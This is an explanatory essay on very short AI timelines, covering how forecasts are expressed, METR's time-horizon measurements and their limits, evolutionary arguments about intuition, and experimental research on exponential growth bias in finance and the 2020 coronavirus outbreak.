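# Very Short AI Timelines and the Human Mind: Judgement, Response and Wellbeing

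## What is a very short AI timeline, and why ask about psychology?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability. Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters publish timelines that range from next year to several decades away. A very short timeline puts substantial probability on transformative AI within about five years. Transformative AI is AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

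Psychology bears on how well people judge AI timelines and on how those timelines affect the people who believe them. The events being forecast have no precedent, so forecasters who fit trends and build models still have to judge which trend matters and how long it will last. Some people have already acted on their forecasts. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he was leaving the AI company Anthropic because he thought it and its rival OpenAI were racing towards AI that improves itself.

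### A date and a distribution

Suppose Ann says "AGI by 2029". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Ben puts a 30% chance on AGI arriving by the end of 2029, 30% on it arriving from 2030 to 2040, and 40% on later or never.

If 2030 opens without AGI, Ann was wrong, and her forecast doesn't tell us what to expect next. Ben had given that outcome 70%. He can drop the years that have passed and rescale the rest, which gives about 43% (30/70) for 2030 to 2040 and 57% for later or never. If Ann says, when pressed, that she meant 90%, an observer can compare the two forecasts. A 2030 without AGI was seven times as likely on Ben's view as on Ann's (70% against 10%), while AGI before then was three times as likely on hers (90% against 30%). Either result should shift the observer's trust towards whoever thought it more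 likely, but it wouldn't settle who reasoned better.

Ben's median, the year by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in the later 2030s, so a newspaper could fairly report that he expects AGI around 2037. But he also sees a 30% chance that it arrives within the next three years, which is enough to make his timeline very short if he thinks AGI would transform society. Much confusion in this debate comes from treating a median as the whole forecast.

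The online essay *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out that not knowing when AI will arrive is different from knowing that it is far off. Someone who has no idea, and so spreads the probability evenly over the next fifty years, still gives a 10% chance that it will arrive in the next five.

### What is supposed to arrive

AGI refers to a level of AI ability that people define differently. According to Axios, OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform people across most economically valuable work. A 2025 forecasting survey, reviewed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used a stricter standard called "high-level machine intelligence". To meet it, unaided machines must do every task, apparently including physical tasks, better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the forecasters surveyed expected this by 2030.

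Transformative AI is defined by its effects. AI could in principle transform the economy without matching people at everything, and AI that did match them could take years to spread through hospitals, courts and building sites. Superintelligence is defined by ability, and means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Some forecasters expect it within months of AGI, because AI would then do the research that improves AI. Others expect a long gap, or a shortage of computing power that slows progress.

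In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the question of whether AI will soon fully automate AI research from the question of whether progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. Davidson became much more confident of the first but only moderately more confident of the second, because experiments need computing power, which adding automated researchers does not provide.

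Two people who both say "2027" may be forecasting different events or attaching different conditions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By their definition, a company would rather rely on such automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Axios reported that OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were already invoking the arrival of AGI in September 2026.

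People who agree about near-term AI progress can also disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree mainly about how much benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, reveal about the distance to AGI, so someone who could predict next year's scores perfectly could hold either view.

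### Why the view is live in late 2026

The most quoted evidence is the time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs the AI model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the chance of success. In simplified form the curve is

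p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. The forecast depends heavily on whether that pace continues. If it held until March 2028, the horizon would reach roughly 590 hours, or some fifteen weeks of full-time work. If the horizon instead doubled every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025, it would reach about 130 hours.

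OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 target is a company's goal for its own product, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement, but it does show that the people with the largest budgets are planning around a very short timeline.

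METR also investigated AI progress inside Anthropic. According to Lifland and colleagues' summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%. They shortened their timelines mainly because of this evidence, most of which outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

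METR bases its time horizons mostly on software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do anything a person can do in 27 hours. It also does not mean that the model works alone for that long. METR compares the models with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first week. A model's success can also vary among tasks of similar length, even near its horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

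The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons is more robust than the estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included uncertainty about human completion times throughout the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so models needed little improvement to get through that range. The growth since March 2025 has been at horizons above 30 minutes.

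The best argument against very short timelines is that AI's test results may not carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of how long a task AI can complete with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is widening. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and over half of the successful tasks of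 four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

These results make it hard to be confident of AGI by 2029. They are much weaker evidence against Ben's 30% estimate, because a gap between performance on tests and at work can close quickly when the underlying ability grows tenfold in a year.

### Calibration, bias and noise

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 30% chance and about 30 happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. The count would usually fall between 21 and 39 if the probabilities were right, so a count of 55 would show that they were too low. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who gives every day the long-run average chance of rain is well calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which days are more likely to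 be wet.

Forecasting errors can be consistent or scattered, and the two kinds need different remedies. One person might forecast the dates of five AI milestones and be late by 10, 14, 12, 11 and 13 months. Moving every forecast a year earlier would remove nearly all of this consistent bias. Another person might be 14 months early, 12 late, 10 early, 13 late and 1 early. These errors average zero, so moving all the forecasts by the same amount wouldn't help. Averaging many people's forecasts would reduce such scattered errors if they were independent. But if everyone shared the one-year bias, the average would still be a year late.

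Arguments from human nature usually predict that people will repeatedly underestimate fast change. Epoch AI found both overestimates and underestimates in the 2025 survey, which fits that prediction less well.

AGI can arrive only once, if at all, so forecasters can't be judged by how often they predict it correctly. They are usually judged on nearer-term questions instead. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast of the longest AI time horizon at the end of 2026. The forecast gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median, though METR had changed the tasks in between. One such result is almost no evidence of calibration.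 Even twenty would be weaker evidence than they seem, because a single surprise in AI progress can push many of the answers the same way.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of AI timelines and psychology often treat three separate claims as one: that people intuitively misjudge fast change, that they respond weakly or badly to forecasts of short timelines, and that believing such a forecast harms wellbeing. Any of these could be true even if the others were false.

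Experiments can test whether intuition underestimates growth. If people consistently give low estimates of a growing quantity, across different materials and even after relevant training, that would support the claim. So would a record of AI forecasts that were too slow far more often than too fast. Errors spread evenly in both directions would count against it. If the errors disappeared when people saw the same numbers in another format, the presentation would be largely responsible. Even a large and stable bias would not show that very short timelines are right, because someone who corrects for it may then extend a curve that is about to flatten and overestimate growth. Findings about intuition also won't resolve Naam's disagreement with the METR trend, which is about what AI can do at work.

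To learn how people respond to short forecasts, researchers can tell one randomly chosen group that experts expect AGI in three years and another that they expect it in thirty. If the two groups then reported nearly the same worry, plans and policy views, that would suggest a weak response, while clear differences would count against one. Researchers would need to measure bad responses, such as resignation or rash decisions, separately. A weak result is hard to interpret because people who disbelieve the forecast have good reason to carry on as before, and so do people who believe it but can do nothing useful about it. Without asking about belief, researchers cannot distinguish either group from people who accept the forecast and fail to act on it.

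A single survey is poor evidence that short timelines harm wellbeing, because people with short timelines could report more distress for other reasons. Anxious people may be quicker to adopt alarming forecasts, and those who work on AI risk may be distressed by long hours or insecure funding. A better test would follow the same people for several years to see whether their distress rises after their timelines shorten, and whether it rises more than among colleagues in similar jobs whose timelines don't change. If it did not, the claim would be doubtful.

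Researchers would also have to separate when people expect AGI from what they expect it to do. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. Another person might expect AGI just as soon and look forward to cured diseases and cheap energy. If only people with expectations like Hubinger's were distressed, the distress would come from expecting catastrophe, and a short timeline would matter mainly by bringing the catastrophe closer.

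## Does evolution give a reason to distrust intuitions about rapid change?

People who think intuition misjudges AI progress often argue that human minds evolved in a world where little changed within a lifetime, so they are poorly suited to judging a technology that changes every few months. This is a claim of evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that worked in ancestral conditions works badly in present ones. A standard example is the taste for sugar, which helped people survive when calories were scarce but contributes to diabetes now that sugar is cheap.

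Applied to AI timelines, the argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection shaped human minds in surroundings that changed slowly.
2. People therefore expect the near future to resemble the recent past.
3. They also react strongly to visible, immediate threats and weakly to other threats.
4. AI progress is fast and abstract.
5. So people's intuitions about AI progress will mislead them.

People who use the argument usually add that AI will arrive sooner than people intuitively expect, but the five steps don't imply this.

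### Where the argument comes from

Cosmides and Tooby (1993) argue in *Evolutionary Psychology* that natural selection can need tens of thousands of years to make even fairly simple changes to the brain. Farming began only about 10,000 years ago, and our ancestors spent well over 99% of their history hunting and gathering in bands of a few dozen people. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that "our modern skulls house a stone age mind". For example, people learn to fear snakes more easily than electric sockets, though sockets are the greater danger in most American communities.

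The inventor Ray Kurzweil applied similar reasoning to forecasts of technology. In an interview for the Computer History Museum, he said that people who saw an animal coming towards them predicted its position linearly, and that this habit is "hard-wired". A linear prediction adds the same amount in every period, which works for an animal crossing a field but not for a quantity that keeps doubling. Thirty steps of one add up to 30, while doubling one thirty times gives about a billion.

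The two ways of predicting also give very different forecasts for AI. METR's time horizon rose from about 1 hour to as much as 27 in the twenty months to November 2026. Extending that rise linearly for another twenty months gives about 53 hours, while multiplying by 27 again gives about 730.

The best-known popular version of this argument is the biologist E. O. Wilson's remark that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". According to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, Wilson said this at a public event in September 2009, when the moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. His answer began "Yes, if we are honest and smart", and was not about forecasting. Brooks (2026), in *Our Evolutionary Blindness to the AI Revolution*, quotes the remark to support a much bolder claim, that people cannot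 see exponential change because they did not evolve to see it.

Academic work on AI and mismatch is more cautious. Lim, Yong and Tan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, say that mismatch occurs when surroundings change faster than psychological mechanisms can adapt. They apply the idea to motives such as self-protection, status and finding a partner. For instance, AI-generated pictures of attractive strangers could make people less satisfied with their own partners, because the mind treats the pictures as real alternatives. This gives some reason to think that AI can trigger evolved reactions, but much less reason to think that people will misjudge AI timelines.

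### How slowly did the ancestral world change?

Stone tools changed slowly, and a hunter-gatherer could safely assume that next year's tools would be like this year's. The climate was much less steady. Neco and Richerson, in *Was human evolution driven by Pleistocene climate change?*, describe ice and sediment cores that show large swings during the last ice age, some of them over less than a thousand years. According to William Calvin's *A Brain for All Seasons*, when cooling and drought came suddenly, the forests burned, animal populations crashed and a single generation had to improvise. If the cooling had taken a few centuries, the forests would have shifted gradually and each generation could have lived as its parents taught it.

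Which kind of adaptation works depends on how fast surroundings change. UC Irvine's *A World Queerer than We Supposed* (2018), a summary of work by the ecologist Peter Richerson, explains that genetic evolution can track changes that are slow enough. Learning from other people works better when conditions shift over anything from part of a generation to several tens of generations. If they shift faster than that, other people's knowledge is mostly out of date and individuals do better to learn for themselves. On this account, an unstable climate would have favoured people who could revise their expectations.

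Some researchers go further and argue that unstable surroundings made human thought flexible in general. *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind* calls this the variability selection hypothesis. *Through Time and Across Traits* accepts that the climate varied as the hypothesis requires, but finds that the hypothesis doesn't explain later changes, including the beginning of farming. Still, ancestral people clearly coped with much that was new. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) point out that humans spread across the globe within the last 60,000 years and now occupy a wider range than any other land species. They think people could do this because they learned from one another.

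The premise about slow surroundings therefore has to be narrowed to the claim that our ancestors probably never met a technology that kept improving by a large, constant percentage every year. This framing fits the definition given by Cosmides and Tooby, who define the environment to which a trait is adapted as the selection pressures that produced it, so the environment can differ from one trait to the next. Daylight stayed much the same while the eye evolved, but game, weather and alliances could change within a day.

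The narrower premise also supports a weaker conclusion. If our ancestors never had to forecast a compounding technology, selection gave them no special skill at doing so, but it doesn't follow that selection gave them a fixed belief that technology stands still. They could have learned that belief from experience, and people with different experience could learn a different one. Kurzweil writes in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that our forebears expected the future to be much like the present, whereas today everyone expects continuous technological progress. If Kurzweil is right, the expectation changed far too quickly for genetic evolution to be responsible, which is some evidence that people learn it from experience.

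### Other explanations for the same mistake

If researchers found that most people expect AI to improve much more slowly than it does, they would still have to explain why. Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Rationality*, argue that an apparent bias may be a mental shortcut, a tendency to make the less harmful mistake, or an artifact of the experiment. Forecasting by adding the same number of hours each year is a shortcut that works well for most quantities over short periods. If people answer wrongly only because a question confused them, they may have no lasting bias.

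A more ordinary explanation is that many people have not followed AI. Someone who judges AI by a chatbot they last tried in 2024 will underestimate the models of 2026, even if their reasoning is sound.

To show that a habit is inherited, researchers would need more evidence than the mistake itself. They could look for it in young children, in societies with very different technology, and in people who have spent their careers around fast growth. Without such tests, researchers can make up a plausible ancestral story for almost any behaviour after the fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists "untestability and story telling" among the objections to the field. The objection has less force against the snake example, because Cosmides and Tooby can cite experiments on how animals and people acquire that fear. Kurzweil's example of the animal in the field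 so far has no comparable experiments to support it.

An inherited habit need not be permanent. Cosmides and Tooby note that people learn mathematics and drive cars with brains that evolved for other purposes, much as surfers rely on a sense of balance that evolved for walking. *Our brains are hard-wired to make poor choices about harm prevention* (Bownds, 2011) quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who refers to research in which a five-minute lesson greatly improved people's decisions in new domains a month later.

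Much of forecasting also relies on external aids. Forecasters can write down their predictions so that they don't misremember them, and use a logarithmic scale to plot steady doubling as a straight line. Institutions can score forecasters and publish the results. Staff at METR can fit a curve to the growth without having an intuitive feel for it. The evolutionary argument therefore applies best to someone who answers off the top of their head and less to a forecaster with a spreadsheet, though that forecaster may still judge by intuition how long the trend will last.

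### The same problem in percentages and in counts

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a different explanation for why people reason badly with numbers. On his view, known as ecological rationality, a way of thinking succeeds or fails according to how well it fits the information people have. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) compares a badly presented problem to Roman numerals fed into a machine built for Arabic numerals. The machine would produce garbage, but that wouldn't show that it can't multiply.

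Their main example is breast cancer screening. In percentages, the problem is:

- A 40-year-old woman who attends routine screening has a 1% chance of having breast cancer.
- If she has it, there is an 80% chance that her mammogram will be positive.
- If she doesn't have it, there is still a 9.6% chance that her mammogram will be positive.

What is the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer? Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

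(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%.

Most people guess far higher. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite a 1982 report in which 95 of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%.

The same problem is easier in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as someone might come across them. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is 7.8%. The counts already reflect how rare the disease is, so the reader needs only one addition and one division.

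Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave fifteen problems of this kind to 60 students at the University of Salzburg. They accepted an answer only if the number was right and the student's written working followed Bayes' rule or a valid shortcut. 16% of answers passed when the problems used percentages in the standard layout, and 46% passed when they used natural frequencies. They explain the difference by evolution, arguing that our ancestors met events one at a time and could keep count of them, whereas percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. On this account, the age of the human mind is a reason to expect good judgement when information comes in a suitable form, whereas the mismatch argument treats it as a reason for distrust.

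Later research confirms the improvement but makes the explanation less certain. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, report pooled estimates of about 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so about three-quarters of people still fail with the better format. They also describe a rival explanation, that counts help because they make it obvious that the 8 women are among the 10, who are among the 1,000. If so, anything else that showed those groups clearly should help too, and no evolved counting mechanism would be necessary. In one study they review, students learned about equally well from wording about chances or frequencies when both came with diagrams.

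Training can help a great deal. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of a group of 160 gynaecologists could solve the screening problem from probabilities, and 87% could after learning to translate the probabilities into counts. People can also get better at using the formula. In an experiment that Fenwick and colleagues describe, learners went from almost no correct answers to about 60%, then fell back to about 20% after five weeks. But when researchers offered rewards, learners stayed at about 70%, and some said they had practised.

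Presentation could matter for AI forecasts in the same way. "The time horizon doubles every 3.6 months" and "27 hours now, 270 in a year, 2,700 in two years" describe the same trend. Experiments can test whether people underestimate exponential growth less when they read the second version.

The screening problem contains every number needed to solve it, but Ben's 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 doesn't come from counting cases. He could instead say that AGI arrives by then in 30 out of 100 possible futures. That may be easier to picture, but nobody has counted those futures, so the new wording adds no evidence for his estimate.

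### Which way would intuition err?

Suppose a rustle in the grass might be a predator. Running from nothing costs 1 unit of effort, and staying put when a predator is there costs 100. If p is the chance of a predator, running is cheaper on average when

100p > 1 − p,

which means whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. An animal that followed this rule would mostly run from harmless noises, and would still do better than one that waited for proof.

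Error management theory generalises from cases like this. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue that if one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful than the other over evolutionary history, selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful one. One of their examples is that listeners tend to expect an approaching sound to reach them sooner than it does, which leaves them time to move. Kurzweil used a similar example, an approaching animal, to explain why people expect too little of technology, but error management theory would explain why people might expect a danger too early.

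Gilbert's work also counts against the popular version. Gilbert (2006), in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It*, argues that people evolved to respond to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, imminent and abrupt. Global warming has none of these features, which in Gilbert's view is why it alarmed so few people. Gilbert even complained that warming was not happening fast enough, because people overlook gradual change, just as they would fail to notice a refrigerator whose hum rose in pitch over several weeks.

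By that reasoning, people should notice rapid AI progress more readily than warming. A forecast of dangerous AI within three years describes something imminent and abrupt, and many such forecasts involve a machine with its own aims. Lim and colleagues expect people to react to human-like AI somewhat as they would to a stranger from another group, with distrust. Someone who reacts this way might find a very short timeline too convincing, especially if it came with a gripping story. Whether fear changes people's estimates is a question for experiments.

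Brooks's main example is Moltbook, a platform where 1.5 million AI agents gathered in early 2026, formed communities and created a religion. People who didn't know about this had simply not heard the news, but Brooks treats their ignorance as evolutionary blindness. Brooks also reports that about 17,000 humans controlled the agents, an average of 88 agents each, so readers who heard only about the religion could easily have overestimated how much the agents were doing by themselves.

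Strong reactions are still poor evidence of inflated beliefs. McKay and Efferson stress that a bias in behaviour is different from a bias in belief. Someone can run from a rustle while correctly thinking there is only a 2% chance of a predator. Similarly, a person who changes career because of a 10% chance of catastrophe may have judged the chance accurately and decided that 10% was too much.

The evolutionary argument is therefore a poor reason to revise a forecast in either direction. If Ben learns only that evolution may have distorted his intuition, he has reason to be less confident in his 30% estimate, but not to raise or lower it. To raise it, he would need evidence that people in his position usually guess too low. Evolution also shaped the mind of Ann, who expects AGI by 2029, so the argument gives her the same reason for doubt.

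### What the argument supports without experiments

The argument does justify giving little weight to a gut feeling that AGI by 2029 is absurd, or that it is obviously coming. Hunters and weather forecasters can develop reliable hunches because they make many predictions and soon find out which were wrong. Nobody has had that practice at predicting the arrival of AGI. The evolutionary premises strengthen this point a little, but the lack of practice would be reason enough without them.

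People also can't check for the bias by examining their own thoughts. Cosmides and Tooby emphasise that most mental processing is unconscious and that conscious experience gives a misleading picture of it. A sceptic may be unable to tell whether doubts about 2029 come from the evidence or from a habit of expecting little change, and someone who believes the forecast may not know if they were persuaded by METR's graph or by a sense of alarm. Researchers can learn more by showing people the start of a growing series, asking them to continue it, and measuring how far their answers fall above or below the true values.

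## How badly do people misjudge exponential growth?

Wagenaar and Sagaria published what appears to be the first experiment of this kind in 1975. They showed people the start of a growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) summarises the results and illustrates the task with an index that rises from 3 in 1971 to 7, 20, 55 and, in 1975, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 in 1980, which many people find hard to believe.

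The answers in the 1975 experiment followed a regular pattern. When a quantity really multiplied by e^b each year (e is about 2.72), people continued it as though it multiplied by

m · e^(βb)

Here b is the true growth rate, β is the share of that rate that people take into account, and m is an adjustment that varies from person to person but is usually 1 or slightly more. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example b is 1, so someone with m = 1 and β = 0.20 would multiply by 1.22 each year and predict about 400 for 1980, which is less than 2% of the right answer.

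Psychologists call this tendency exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found in *Exponential extrapolation of time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that seeing more of a series doesn't help people extrapolate it. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of the research, notes that even people with an advanced education in mathematics show the bias.

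### Loans, savings and a way to measure the bias

Economists took up the subject because debts and savings compound. McKenzie and Liersch (2011), in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, found that most participants expected retirement savings to grow in a straight line over forty years. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used American household surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people to work out the interest rate on a loan from its monthly repayments. Of those who answered, 98% gave too low a rate. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after the study controlled for many other differences.

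The 98% figure probably overstates how many people misjudge compounding. Suppose someone borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year. The $200 of interest looks like 20%, but the borrower owes the full $1,000 only during the first month, so the true annual rate is about 35%. A person could get that rate wrong without misunderstanding exponential growth. The surveys also asked only one such question and paid nothing for a correct answer.

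In a cleaner test, Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, asked 569 American adults from a nationally representative panel ten questions about the value of growing assets, such as how much $100 would be worth after 20 periods at 10% interest. Participants had a week to answer, could use any tools they liked, and earned 80 cents for each answer within 10% of the truth.

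Levy and Tasoff describe each person's errors with a single number, a, which stands for accuracy. If a quantity grows at rate i for T periods, the person perceives it as multiplying by

(1 + a·i)^T + (1 − a)·i·T

In the formula, a fraction a of the interest compounds and the rest earns no further interest. This gives the correct answer when a = 1 and straight-line growth when a = 0. In the $100 question, a person with a = 1 says $673, a person with a = 0 says $300, and a person with a = 0.5 says about $365, which is less than halfway between the two.

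The median participant had an a of 0.53. A third had an a of zero, meaning they ignored compounding completely, and only 4% were fully accurate, even though anyone could have used a spreadsheet. The 6% who reported using an online calculator did much better, with an average a of 0.84, though they may have been better at such problems anyway.

Age, sex and education did not predict a person's accuracy. The errors weren't simply random, since 62% of the people who ignored compounding in the first ten questions did so again in a second set. Three-quarters of participants answered correctly when the asset grew for only one period. They could work out 4% of $100 but went wrong when growth had to build on earlier growth.

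The size of the error depends on the growth rate. At 5% growth per period over 20 periods, an estimate that ignores compounding is only 25% too low, so a person can go most of their life without noticing the mistake.

### The same error applied to AI

AI's time horizon grows far faster than a savings account. If the 27-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows by about 21% a month. Putting 21% into Levy and Tasoff's formula, with one month as the period, gives these forecasts:

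| Months ahead | Correct compounding (a = 1) | Median participant (a = 0.53) | Straight line (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 hours | 67 hours | 61 hours |
| 12 | 270 hours | 129 hours | 96 hours |
| 24 | 2,700 hours | 414 hours | 165 hours |

After six months, the three forecasts are close enough that measurement error could hide the difference. After two years, the median participant expects about ten weeks of full-time work, while the correct figure is well over a year. Someone whose intuition seemed accurate for the first six months would have had little warning of this later error.

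The 96-hour forecast depends on using a month as the period. Levy and Tasoff point out that shorter periods give people more compounding to ignore. With daily steps, the straight-line forecast for next year falls to about 90 hours, and with steps of 3.6 months it rises to 117 hours. If someone hears that the horizon "grows tenfold a year", there is only one step, so even a person with a = 0 gets 270 hours. Payday lenders have an incentive to quote short periods. Levy and Tasoff mention a British lender that advertised "1 percent per day", which compounds to almost 3,800% a year.

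The table shows what would follow if people treated AI like an interest problem. It does not measure what they expect from AI, and people rarely have a growth rate in front of them when they think about it.

### Coronavirus cases in March 2020

Early in the pandemic, researchers could study how people judged the growth of something they cared about. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days.

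In the first study, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 46%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. The study tested knowledge of the news as well as intuition about growth, because participants who hadn't seen the figures had to make them up.

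In the second study, half the participants first read a three-sentence correction, which explained that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a steady pace when they actually double every three days. These participants gave more accurate curves, although they still fell short of the true one, and they supported social distancing more than the others did.

The third study is the most informative because both groups received the same facts. Everyone read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. One group answered straight away. The other first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. This second group's final estimates were 2.73 times as large, and it too supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly. A statistical analysis was consistent with the idea that the higher estimates caused the extra support.

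Levy and Tasoff's results suggest why the steps worked. Most people can calculate one period of growth, so they should make no error if they repeat that step, but hardly anyone breaks the problem up unprompted. When Levy and Tasoff asked how large a deposit made one period later would have to be to match an earlier one, only 19% of participants answered correctly. Most seem not to have noticed that the other nine periods applied to both deposits and so cancelled out.

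The correction probably changed people's support for distancing, but it's unclear by how much. The differences in support had p-values of 0.019 and 0.024, meaning that gaps at least that large would be unusual if the correction had done nothing. A German experiment, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, also reduced the bias with a short lesson and raised approval of distancing. So in at least one setting, people who saw the growth more clearly became more willing to accept burdensome measures against it.

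### What reduces the error

Short lessons have a mixed record outside the pandemic. Levy and Tasoff gave 185 of their participants a graph of how $100 would grow at the relevant interest rate over any period they chose. For the simplest questions, participants could read the answer off the graph. Yet those with the graph were no more accurate than the 384 people without it. Levy and Tasoff suspect that the people who would have used it were already using their own tools. Lammers and colleagues think their lessons succeeded because the virus was frightening and constantly in the news, which made people more willing to learn.

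People also have trouble judging what help they need. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, found that the amount participants would pay for help with arithmetic had little to do with how much it would improve their answers. If someone treats exponential growth as linear, a calculator won't correct that mistake.

Changing the question works better. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 Swiss university students, none of them in science or engineering, about a country with 974 infections. They told some students that cases grew by 26% a day and others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Students had to estimate either the number of cases in 30 days or the time it would take to reach a million, and were asked not to use calculators.

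| Description of growth | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases in 30 days | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases in 30 days | about 1,000,000 | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days to 1,000,000 cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days to 1,000,000 cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

Doubling times helped a good deal, and asking for a date helped more. Schonger and Sele also asked about a slower outbreak that doubled every eight days and would take 80 days to reach a million. The median answer was 90 days when people were given the growth rate and 80 when they were given the doubling time. Someone with no idea might naturally guess a month, which could explain the perfect median of 30 days for the faster outbreak but not these answers.

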